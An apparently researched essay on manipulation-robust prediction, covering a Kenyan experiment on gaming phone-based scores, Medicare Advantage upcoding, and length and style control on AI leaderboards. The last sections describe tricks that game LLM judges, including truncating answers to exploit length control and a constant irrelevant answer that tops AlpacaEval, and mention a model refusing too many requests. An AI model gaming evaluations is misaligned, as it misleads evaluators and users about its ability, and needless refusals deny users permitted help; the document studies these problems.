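| Texts received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls but cuts the weight on outgoing texts by nearly three quarters. At the estimated costs, someone of ordinary gaming ability could raise their payment by about 5.4 shillings under the standard rule, mostly by texting less, and by about 1.2 shillings under the robust rule.

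The robust method shrank weights and also dropped features, giving no weight to texts received. The researchers limited every rule to three features so that participants could read it on a small screen.

### What happened when people saw the formula

In the last, eight-week stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Other rules were designed to detect intelligence, marital status, technical skill, or how much people used their phones. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a standard or robust rule, and randomly decided whether to show the formula with a calculator for working out the payment.

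The table shows the average error across all these targets, measured as the root mean squared difference between the payment each person received and the payment due for their true characteristic.

| | Standard rules | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour, before any incentive | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| In use, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Forecast for disclosed formula | $7.78 | $4.02 |

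Disclosing the standard rules raised their error by 23 per cent. The disclosed robust rules had an error 9.3 per cent above that of the secret standard rules, or about 8 per cent in an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020). Disclosing the robust rules raised their own error by about 11 per cent.

When both kinds of rule were public, the robust rules had an 11 per cent lower error, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.021$). For income alone, the improvement was 5 per cent and could easily be due to chance.

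When people saw the formula, about 75 per cent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 38.5 per cent when people knew only the target and had to guess. Few of the individual changes were statistically significant.

The researchers forecast the error of the disclosed robust rules fairly accurately, but greatly overestimated the error of the standard rules. They suggest that the method works by avoiding weights that would cause heavy gaming, even if it can't predict exactly how much. One possible reason for the overestimate is that people responded less to deductions than to rewards in the first stage. The cost formula treats the two alike, and most of the predicted gaming of the standard income rule came from a deduction for texts.

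The 23 per cent increase may also be larger than it would be for a typical scoring rule. The researchers chose targets partly because the standard and robust methods gave different rules for them, and they acknowledge that this favours targets that are sensitive to gaming.

### Excluding the cheap features

No participant faced a standard rule with the easily manipulated features removed. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) simulates such rules using the manipulation costs from the experiment.

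| Rule | Income, secret | Income, disclosed | Intelligence, secret | Intelligence, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, all features | $3.572 | $3.876 | $4.972 | $4.988 |
| Standard, costlier half only | $3.602 | $3.602 | $4.991 | $4.991 |
| Standard, costliest quarter only | $3.615 | $3.615 | $4.999 | $4.999 |
| Robust, all features | $3.584 | $3.591 | $4.973 | $4.975 |

Excluding the half of the features that were easiest to manipulate produced nearly all of the robust method's improvement after disclosure for income, but performed slightly worse than the unchanged standard rule for intelligence. When the researchers allowed only the quarter of features that were hardest to manipulate, the intelligence rule had no features left and would have paid everyone the same.

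Even the error of that flat payment was less than three cents higher than that of the best intelligence rule. Phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income or intelligence, perhaps because the participants were fairly similar and the researchers observed them for a short time. A fairly small amount of gaming could therefore cancel out the benefit of using phone data.

The simulation favours the robust method because the researchers kept the lasso penalty at the level they had set for the full list of features. A lighter penalty might have retained more of the features that are hard to manipulate. But it also favours exclusion in another way, because the remaining features are estimated to be extremely hard to manipulate. Simulated applicants therefore barely change them, and disclosure does no harm to the restricted rules. Yet the restricted income rules counted long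 calls, which people could probably increase if enough money were at stake.

A designer may not need precise costs. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers in the United States, to guess how much Kenyans would change various behaviours for money. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the costs measured in the experiment, but a robust income rule based on them still achieved about four fifths of the improvement from using the measured costs, with a simulated error of $3.644 after disclosure. For intelligence, the guesses made almost no difference.

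Many companies keep their rules secret and retrain them when they stop working. In one of the researchers' simulations, this made the weight on an easily faked feature swing up and down. A standard regression gave the feature a weight of 3, so people gamed it, and a regression on the gamed data cut the weight to almost zero. People then had no reason to game the feature, so it predicted well again and the next regression restored its weight. Fitting each new rule to all the past data stopped the swings and brought the error close to the robust method's. A designer who drops a feature because it has stopped predicting well should therefore not restore it just because it predicts well again when nobody has a reason to fake it.

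### Small payments and short challenges

Random assignment makes it fairly clear that disclosure reduced the rules' accuracy, but the size of the effect for a bigger loan or a lasting benefit is less clear. Participants could earn at most about $10 a week from a challenge and averaged less than $4 under the disclosed rules. Those average earnings were close to the typical Kenyan digital loan of $4.80, but a larger loan could make it worthwhile to buy 30 SIM cards or pay someone else to make calls.

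Each challenge also lasted less than a week. A permanent public rule would give people time to share tricks or write software that sends texts automatically. Estimates based on a few days of extra calling may therefore overstate how hard such a rule would be to game over several years.

Other parts of the design could have led to more gaming than a lender would see. The app openly invited people to look like high earners, and nobody risked debt or prosecution. Payments also rose gradually with the score, so almost everyone had a reason to respond, whereas a lender's cut-off mainly motivates people near it. Because the experiment involved no loans, it provides no evidence about repayment.

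### Eligibility for social programmes

The stakes are higher in social programmes. Governments that can't observe income often use a *proxy means test*, which estimates a household's poverty from things like its size and possessions. Households can respond by hiding possessions.

Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues studied the effect of adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census in Indonesia. Björkegren and colleagues report that the question led people to underreport flat-screen ownership by 16 per cent in a follow-up survey, to appear less wealthy. Adding a feature to an eligibility score can therefore also reduce the accuracy of other data about the same households.

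In Colombia, Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover studied an eligibility score whose formula had become known to local officials. They found manipulation equivalent to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. They also report anecdotes of people moving or hiding their assets, and borrowing and lending children, presumably to change how large their households appeared. Disclosure was not randomly assigned, so this is weaker evidence of causation than the Kenyan evidence, but it shows how much money gaming can involve when a score controls access to public benefits.

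Adding criteria can also make a rule harder to enforce. Paul Niehaus and colleagues (2013) found that when officials can be corrupt, using more poverty indicators can make benefits less likely to reach the right people, because eligibility becomes harder to verify. Kaur and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between statistical gains and enforceability.

Suppose a programme excludes any household that owns a motorcycle. Neighbours and auditors can easily notice if an official takes a bribe to enrol a motorcycle owner. If the programme instead uses a weighted sum of 20 household characteristics, neighbours and auditors may not be able to tell whether the same household qualifies. The longer formula might predict poverty better when everyone answers honestly, but it gives a corrupt official more answers to falsify and less chance of being caught.

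An official can falsify several answers on a poverty form almost as easily as one, while an auditor has to check each of them. Dropping a criterion that predicts poverty well can therefore improve a programme if it makes the remaining rule easy enough to check. In a spam filter, by contrast, extra features can help because the spammer has to disguise more words.

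## Medicare payment scores with diagnoses removed

Medicare, which insures older and disabled Americans, has been removing diagnoses from its formula for paying private insurers since 2014, because the insurers recorded them unusually often. Members can choose a private plan through Medicare Advantage, and more than half of those eligible did in 2025. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a yearly review by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects that the government will pay these plans $615 billion in 2026. That is far more money than was involved in the Kenyan experiment, and the insurers have had years to learn the formula.

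### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

A plan receives a yearly amount for each member, multiplied by the member's *risk score*. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sets the scores with a linear regression fitted to the records of people in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. The regression predicts a person's medical spending from age, sex, a few other characteristics and the diagnoses recorded the year before. The current version sorts diagnoses into 115 conditions, each with its own weight.

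The raw score is the sum of the weights that apply to a person. CMS divides it by a factor that keeps the average at 1 as scores drift upwards over the years, then cuts it by a fixed percentage. For 2026 the payment is

$$\text{base amount} \times \frac{\text{raw score}}{1.067} \times (1 - 0.059).$$

*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. His raw score is 1.034, so with a base amount of $12,000 his plan receives $10,943. If the plan then searches his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, his raw score rises by 0.186 and the payment rises to $12,911.

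The man may really be obese, but the weights come from traditional Medicare, where doctors might never have recorded his obesity. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for procedures, so they have little reason to record every condition. The plan gets nearly $2,000 more for him, although his expected cost of care is the same as before. Incomplete recording in traditional Medicare also makes the weights too large, because the regression attributes the cost of unrecorded illnesses to the recorded ones.

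Researchers call the difference in recording habits *coding intensity*. They use *upcoding* to mean recording more diagnoses, or more severe ones, to earn more money. Some upcoding is fraud, but much of it isn't.

Insurers have two main tools that traditional Medicare lacks or uses less. In a *chart review*, staff or contractors search medical records for diagnoses that doctors left off their bills. A *health risk assessment* is a questionnaire about a member's health, sometimes completed during a home visit that the plan arranges. MedPAC estimates that diagnoses found only through these two tools brought plans about $34 billion in 2023 and account for about half of the difference in coding. Some insurers also pay doctors for each diagnosis, or buy their practices. MedPAC cites a working paper in which members' scores rose by 25 per cent within two years of their doctor joining a corporate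 practice, with no matching rise in the care they used.

### How inflated the scores are

Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, found that people in private plans had risk scores 6 to 16 per cent higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (2025) used death rates to adjust for differences in how sick the plans' members were, and estimated that the average excess was 8.4 per cent in 2014. Among the eight largest insurers, the excess ranged from 3.4 to 12.7 per cent.

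The differences between insurers are also large in dollar terms. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025) covered 193 insurers. The average score in Medicare Advantage was 1.26, against 1.07 for comparable people in traditional Medicare, according to ACDIS's *MA plans reap billions from more intense diagnostic coding, study finds*. UnitedHealth, the largest insurer, collected an estimated $13.9 billion extra in one year, over 40 per cent of the extra revenue for all insurers, while Kaiser Permanente's coding was only slightly more intense than traditional Medicare's.

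MedPAC projects that scores in 2026 will be about 10 per cent too high before the 5.9 per cent cut and about 4 per cent too high after it, which will cost $22 billion. It puts the total overpayment at $76 billion, but most of that arises because plans tend to attract people who cost less than their scores predict, even when nobody has inflated the scores.

Insurers dispute the size of the problem. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) cites an analysis by CMS's own leaders that found an excess of only 1.5 to 2 per cent. According to KFF, most of the disagreement arises because CMS's analysts applied the newest formula to 2022 data, before the formula was in use, while MedPAC estimated the excess for 2026. Both figures could be right if the excess grew by a little over half a percentage point a year in between.

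A better objection is that private plans' members may be sicker than other people of the same age and sex, which would make MedPAC's estimate too high. MedPAC compares people of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status, and attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. It describes a study that checked some conditions against laboratory data and medical records, and found that diabetes was more common in private plans but obesity and chronic kidney disease weren't. Yet in the data that determine payments, plans reported obesity 96 per cent more often than traditional Medicare did, and moderate kidney disease 56 per cent more often.

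*The mechanics of risk adjustment and incentives for coding intensity* also suggests that how diagnoses are recorded explains much of the gap. It matched people in private plans with people in traditional Medicare whose doctors belonged to accountable care organisations, groups that share in any savings they make. The two groups looked about equally sick in ordinary medical records. Health risk assessments then raised scores by 1.2 per cent in the traditional Medicare group and 3.6 per cent in the private plans. Together, assessments and chart reviews raised the private plans' scores by 9.8 per cent.

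### Removing, equalising and cutting

CMS can remove a diagnosis from the formula. In an example from MedPAC, a plan would have received $8,010 in 2022 for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, and $11,630 if it also recorded vascular disease. The model CMS phased in from 2024 to 2026 no longer counts many of the codes for vascular disease, so a plan gains nothing by looking for them. It also drops two conditions entirely, protein-calorie malnutrition and angina (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart). Among the fifth of plan contracts with the most intense coding, angina had appeared 2.5 times as often as in traditional Medicare.

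CMS dealt with diabetes differently, giving the same weight in the 2024 model to diabetes with no complications, acute complications or chronic complications. It did this because plans recorded uncomplicated diabetes less often than traditional Medicare did, but diabetes with complications far more often, which suggests that they were finding complications in people already known to be diabetic.

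Suppose uncomplicated diabetes adds $1,000 a year to a person's costs, complicated diabetes adds $3,000, and the two are equally common. Moving a patient from the first group to the second earns a plan $2,000 if the groups have separate weights, but nothing if they share a weight of $2,000. Under the shared weight, the plan still has a reason to find diabetes in people without a diagnosis, and it receives $1,000 too little for every patient who truly has complications. But the formula uses the fact that a person has diabetes, which it could not do if CMS removed all three conditions.

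The fixed percentage cut is the bluntest of these measures because it lowers all insurers' scores by the same proportion. Congress requires a cut of at least 5.9 per cent, and CMS has never exceeded that minimum. In KFF's example, the cut lowers the reward for recording obesity from $2,092 to $1,968, so the incentive is almost unchanged. An insurer whose scores are 20 per cent too high still has scores 13 per cent too high after the cut, while one that codes like traditional Medicare ends up with scores 5.9 per cent too low. MedPAC calculates that a cut of 9.3 per cent would cancel the average excess in 2026, but it would leave those two insurers' scores 9 per cent too high and 9.3 per cent too low, respectively.

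These errors also affect which plans people choose, because plans can spend part of the money on extra benefits such as dental care. MedPAC compares three hypothetical plans with the same members, whose care costs $900 a month each. A plan of average quality with a risk score of 0.97 has $15 a month to spend on extras. An otherwise identical plan that raises its score to 1.03 by recording more diagnoses has $52. A plan with the top quality rating and a score of 0.97 has $49, so in this example recording more diagnoses gives a plan more to spend on extras than earning the quality bonus does.

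MedPAC has recommended since 2016 that CMS first remove the causes of the difference in coding and then adjust scores for any difference that remains. One correction it suggests is to sort plans into groups with high, medium and low coding intensity and cut each group's scores by a different amount.

### What the 2024 model changed

CMS scored members' 2024 records under both the old model and the new one. Johnson (2026), in *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year*, found that scores in private plans were 18 per cent too high under the old model and 9 per cent too high under the new one. Only a third of each payment depended on the new model in 2024, but the change still saved about $10 billion.

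The new model mostly affected the insurers that coded most intensely, as the table shows. Both columns are before the 5.9 per cent cut.

| Excess in the insurer's scores, old model | Average change under the new model, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Over 25% | −23.3 |
| 20 to 25% | −11.5 |
| 15 to 20% | −8.5 |
| 10 to 15% | −5.5 |
| 5 to 10% | −5.0 |
| 0 to 5% | −7.9 |
| −10 to 0% | −1.6 |

The exception is the group with an excess of 0 to 5 per cent. These insurers lost more than their whole excess even before the fixed cut of 5.9 per cent. Insurers with similar excesses under the old model could also end up with very different ones under the new model. Three had excesses between 14.5 and 14.9 per cent, which fell to 11.8, 8.6 and 0.5 per cent.

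The comparison can't separate the effect of removing diagnoses from that of equalising weights, because CMS made both changes at once and refitted the model on newer data. It also measures little of how insurers responded, because the 2024 scores depend on diagnoses from 2023, the year CMS proposed the new model, when insurers had had little time to change which diagnoses they looked for. The fall of about 9 points is therefore close to the effect of applying the new formula to insurers' existing coding practices.

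Insurers can still report many diagnoses that raise their payments. Johnson examined the ten conditions that contributed most to the excess under the old model. The codes that CMS removed accounted for 30 per cent of the difference in how often private plans and traditional Medicare recorded these conditions. The other 70 per cent came from codes that still count, mainly for diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and morbid obesity. More than half of the total difference came from 29 codes. These percentages are based on the number of diagnoses rather than the payments attached to them. Some of the difference for diabetes may come from complications, which no longer raise the payment above that for diabetes alone.

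An earlier change provides some evidence that insurers adapt. Between 2014 and 2016, CMS phased in a model without some of the diagnoses that private plans recorded most often, which lowered the excess by about 2.5 percentage points. According to MedPAC, coding intensity then grew faster than usual between 2014 and 2015. The excess that remained after the fixed cut rose from 2 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in 2023. Removing diagnoses therefore did not keep the excess down, although coding intensity tends to grow anyway, so insurers' switching to the remaining diagnoses can't explain all of the rise.

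MedPAC had forecast that the new model would lower the 2024 excess by 6.9 points, allowing for some similar adaptation, but the actual reduction was 8.8 points. For its 2026 projection, MedPAC assumes that coding under the new model will grow by 0.7 points a year, the recent rate under the old one. If insurers are now learning which of the remaining diagnoses pay best, the 2026 excess will be higher than the projected 10 per cent.

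Members of private plans seem to have lost little so far. KFF cites an analysis that found insurers passed on 17 to 24 per cent of the expected payment reduction in the first two years, through smaller benefits or higher charges. The money available for extra benefits still reached a record in 2026.

### Excluding chart reviews

CMS can also keep a condition in the formula but reject some sources of evidence for it. For 2027 it will ignore most diagnoses from *unlinked* chart reviews, those the insurer hasn't tied to a specific visit or hospital stay. It will also ignore diagnoses from audio-only appointments. Diabetes will still count if a doctor records it at an ordinary visit. In terms of Kaur and colleagues' model, removing a diagnosis sets its weight to zero, whereas excluding a source makes the diagnosis harder to add.

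KFF's *Chart Reviews Increase Payments to Medicare Advantage Insurers* reports that 62 per cent of members had at least one chart review, and that reviews added a condition that affected the scores of 17 per cent of members. Insurers used chart reviews far more often to add diagnoses than to delete them.

CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) estimates that the exclusion will lower scores by 1.53 per cent. The reduction would have been 1.78 per cent without CMS's exception for people who switch insurers. CMS also expects coding practices and changes in the population to raise scores by 2.5 per cent in 2027, more than the exclusion lowers them.

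Insurers can probably avoid part of the loss. Unlinked reviews produced only a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added in 2022, according to KFF, and insurers may put more effort into linking diagnoses to visits. Fiedler (2026), an economist at the Brookings Institution, considered a broader ban on diagnoses from chart reviews and health risk assessments in a letter to CMS. Insurers could respond by paying doctors to list every possible diagnosis on their bills, or by encouraging members to make extra visits where doctors could record the same conditions. That would take up doctors' and patients' time and might cost more than the reviews. HealthLeaders reported that Richard Kronick, a former federal health policy researcher, called CMS's proposal "at least a mildly encouraging sign" but had doubts about how plans would respond.

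Checking diagnoses more strictly might also make them harder to add, but CMS has found this difficult. It recovered $13.7 million from audits of 37 contracts for 2007, counting only the errors it found in its samples. A 2023 rule would have let it apply a sample's error rate to a whole contract, but a court struck the rule down in September 2025, and CMS has filed a notice of appeal. Audits also wouldn't catch a true, well-documented diagnosis that a doctor in traditional Medicare would not have recorded.

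### Payments for real illness

If a plan's members really are malnourished, removing malnutrition from the formula may leave the plan with too little money to care for them and give it a reason to avoid such people. The loss is smaller if other recorded conditions predict the same costs. Sherri Rose showed in 2016 that a formula with fewer variables can keep much of the accuracy of a fuller one, but accuracy on average doesn't guarantee fair payment for a small group with an unusual illness.

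Fiedler raises the same problem with excluding sources. There is evidence that diagnoses from chart reviews and health risk assessments are of some use in predicting a person's future costs. Without them, the formula may be harder to game but worse at distinguishing plans with sicker members from plans with healthier ones.

For 2027 CMS had also proposed to refit the weights using diagnoses from 2023 and spending from 2024, without changing the list of conditions. Many insurers and other groups objected that the new weights would underestimate the costs of people with several chronic illnesses. According to CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), scores would have fallen by 6.0 per cent for people with kidney conditions and 5.7 per cent for those with lung conditions, but risen by 8.6 per cent for people with transplants.

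CMS replied that a lower weight doesn't mean that the payment is less than the patient's care costs. It found that doctors in traditional Medicare had also begun to record more diagnoses between 2019 and 2024, and that this was the main reason the weights changed. This is plausible, because if doctors start to record kidney disease in milder cases, the average patient with that diagnosis costs less, and the weight should fall. CMS also reported that the old and new weights were similarly accurate by the usual measures, but conceded that these measures don't fully show how well a model will predict costs in the year it is used. In the end it kept the 2024 model for another year to give insurers more time to adjust to it.

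Some proposals would replace some diagnoses with information that is harder to manipulate. *Use of patient health survey data for risk adjustment* (2025) combines a shorter list of diagnoses with people's answers to health surveys. It found that this would reduce the incentive to upcode and modestly reduce the incentive to seek out healthier members. Another proposal would infer how sick people are from the care they receive, but Fiedler warns that plans would then gain by providing unnecessary care. Upcoding mostly creates paperwork, so a formula based entirely on treatment could do more harm even if it were harder to game.

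### Dropping ten more groups

In 2025 Kronick and colleagues proposed going further than the 2024 model by excluding the ten groups of diagnoses that contributed most to the difference in coding. Michael Geruso had made a milder proposal in UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015), arguing that the formula should give less weight to the conditions most open to manipulation.

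Kaur and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation:

1. They generated health records for 5,000 imaginary Medicare members, based on a national survey whose participants had nothing to gain from reporting more illness. Only 30 of the formula's 115 conditions appeared in these records, partly because the survey restricts the release of rare combinations.
2. They calculated each member's costs using CMS's published weights.
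3. They estimated how easily insurers could inflate each condition, based on the differences in coding that Kronick and colleagues had reported.
4. They fitted several payment rules to the honest records, assumed that insurers would then inflate each condition in proportion to its weight and its ease of faking, and measured the error.

The best results came from choosing the conditions and the ridge penalty together. A rule with 25 conditions had an error about 40 per cent lower than ridge regression on all 30. It also did better than rules made by excluding the top ten groups, or by choosing conditions by ease of faking alone, by predictive value alone, or without shrinking the weights. A rule with 20 conditions had the lowest error, by a small margin.

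Kronick and colleagues wanted to exclude ten groups, six of which appeared in the simulated records. The 25-condition rule kept all six, so the five conditions it dropped were all ones that Kronick and colleagues would have kept. This agrees with Kaur and colleagues' theory, in which being easy to fake isn't enough reason to drop a condition.

No insurer took part in this test, however. The researchers assumed how insurers would respond, and used that assumption both to choose the rule and to judge the result. They also gave their method exact values for how easy each condition was to fake. Real insurers might concentrate on a few profitable diagnoses or buy more doctors' practices, which could change the ranking of the rules.

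The simulated costs come from the weights in the 2024 model, so in the simulation complicated diabetes costs no more than uncomplicated diabetes, and malnutrition and angina add no cost. The simulation therefore also can't show whether CMS was right to give both kinds of diabetes the same weight or to remove malnutrition and angina.

The simulation also gives every insurer the same ability to inflate scores, as Kaur and colleagues acknowledge. The ten largest insurers' actual scores in 2024 ranged from about 8 per cent below traditional Medicare's level to about 20 per cent above it. If every insurer did have the same ability, CMS could remove the inflation by subtracting a single amount from every score. A more convincing test would let simulated insurers differ as much as real ones do, and check whether the 25-condition rule still does better than dropping the ten groups.

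## AI leaderboards that adjust for length and style

Public leaderboards for language models rank them by how often their answers win when a judge, either a person or another language model, compares two answers to the same prompt. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to produce whatever kind of answer the judge prefers. Operators can't hide an answer's length from the judge, so to remove its influence they add length to the regression that produces the ranking, then calculate each model's score as if all answers were equally long.

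### Win rates at equal length

AlpacaEval is an automatic leaderboard with 805 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The judge tends to prefer longer answers, but the developers originally didn't correct for this because people showed a similar preference. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, they found that models could exploit the judge's preference in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

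Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore fit a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh(\Delta/s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is how hard prompt $x$ is for the baseline. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length counts for less. The researchers calculate the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities over all prompts.

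Suppose the model term is −0.4, $\phi_m$ is 1 and the prompt term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the model has a 59 per cent chance of winning. If the two answers are equally long, its chance is 40 per cent.

Each model has its own $\phi_m$, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change other models' scores. But the regression has to estimate $\phi_m$ from differences between that model's own answers. If a model's answers were always longer than the baseline's by about the same amount, there would be little variation to estimate $\phi_m$ from, and the model's adjusted score might still include some credit for length.

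The adjustment raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 models compared, the improvement could be due to chance ($p = 0.07$). Chatbot Arena's main ranking didn't adjust for length at the time, so the result suggests that the automatic judge rewarded length more than people did, or that developers had tuned their models to that judge. The largest falls in rank were among open models that had been through preference training. One with unusually long answers dropped eight places, while an older, terser version of GPT-4 rose 20.

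### Telling a model to be brief or wordy

A developer can change the length of a model's answers simply by instructing the model. Dubois and colleagues told models to be as concise or as detailed as possible and measured how much their win rates changed.

| Model | Win rate | Brief | Usual | Wordy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Adjusted | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
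| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Adjusted | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Raw | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Adjusted | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Adjusted | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The summary measure, a normalised standard deviation of win rates across the three instructions, fell from 25 to 10 per cent. The improvement was very large for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. For the older GPT-4, the gap in win rate between brief and wordy answers shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 points, and the normalised deviation fell mainly because all its win rates rose. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful.

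The adjustment also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut each one to a few characters unless it was much better than the baseline's answer and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to the short answers and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. This raised the win rate from 3.7 per cent before adjustment to 25.9 per cent after. Adding a small penalty on $\phi_m$, which makes the regression attribute losses to the model first, reduced the adjusted win rate to 12.2 per cent and hardly affected models whose answers had not been manipulated.

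A simpler method averages a model's win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with its win rate on shorter ones. The same trick raised this average by 40.8 points because the few good answers it left intact could make up most of the longer group, which counts for half the score.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena), users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, surprised many people by ranking near the top. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributed this partly to the model's distinctive lists and line breaks, and partly to Claude 3.5 Sonnet refusing too many requests.

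The operators responded in August 2024 with *style control*, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. Arena already estimated each model's strength $\beta$ with the formula that reward models use for pairs of answers. Style control adds terms for four features, namely length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

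Each $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers' values for feature $k$, divided by the sum of those values and then rescaled. Before rescaling, answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The ranking uses only the $\beta$ values.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If these coefficients are per standard deviation, a one-standard-deviation advantage in length gives an answer about a 56 per cent chance of beating one from an equally strong model, and the same advantage in lists gives it about a 51 per cent chance.

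When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Formatted answers tend to be longer, so the formatting terms picked up part of the effect of length. The table shows how each version of the regression changed the overall ranking. Models can share a rank when the votes don't separate them clearly.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
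|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The first four models were tied before the adjustment for length and style, and afterward ranged from 4th to 18th. On harder prompts, GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

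Arena estimates one set of style coefficients for all models, so a single developer has little influence over them. But the length term may reduce how much some refusals lower a model's score, much as a length penalty can favour refusals in training. When a short refusal loses, the regression attributes part of the loss to its length. Part of Claude's rise may therefore come from its refusals counting less against it.

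In 2026 Arena published its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the unadjusted ranking the default for search again in August 2025, after noticing that style affects votes differently there. In May 2026 it added two more terms to the regression for votes collected during ordinary chats. One corrects for users' tendency to favour the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage a model has when the earlier part of the conversation came from a model made by the same company.

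### When length is part of the answer

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis can't separate the effect of length from that of quality when the two go together, as when an answer to a reasoning question explains each step. If half of the length coefficient reflects useful explanation and half reflects padding, the adjustment removes both, and a model that explains its reasoning scores lower than it should. The fairest score is then between the adjusted and unadjusted scores, so there is good reason to publish both.

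A second leaderboard shows how an adjustment can remove real quality. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes rankings based on comparisons that users make during their normal chats. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20 per cent of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 per cent. Scale AI adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Users preferred slower answers, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought.

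Some models take longer to respond because they reason before answering, and Claude models with extended thinking beat the same models without it on difficult prompts. If more reasoning produces both a better answer and a longer wait, adjusting for the wait removes some of the benefit of reasoning. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 2nd to 7th, though it fell only to 3rd with all three adjustments. The formatting adjustment is easier to defend for OpenAI's o3, which rose from 9th to 5th, because o3 often returned plain text where other models used formatting.

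Users may also value good presentation. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used Arena votes to estimate how much the available chatbots improved for users between July 2024 and July 2025. For practical guidance, 44 to 47 per cent of the gain came from qualities such as tone, readability and formatting, while for mathematics and coding, about 70 per cent came from more capable models. LMArena has argued that it is good when testing helps developers optimise for what millions of people prefer.

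Votes record only which answer someone liked at the time, so they can't show whether that answer was also useful. A better test would be to rewrite the same answer at several lengths without changing its content, as Fein and colleagues did to test reward models, and then check how well people could use each version. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

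Caoui also found that bold text, tables and lists helped most when people wanted information or practical guidance. A single coefficient for all prompts can't reflect this variation. Suppose each unit of formatting adds 0.4 to a model's score on how-to questions and 0.1 in casual chat, and the leaderboard subtracts 0.25 for both. A developer then gains 0.15 for each unit added to how-to answers or removed from casual ones. That would raise the adjusted score without making the model more capable, although users would probably welcome the change.

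### A constant answer that won

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tried to game three benchmarks with a "model" that ignored the prompt and returned the same irrelevant text every time. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 86.5 per cent, compared with 57.5 per cent for the best verified model. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, about level with the best model there, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The researchers prepared the text without using the benchmarks' own prompts.

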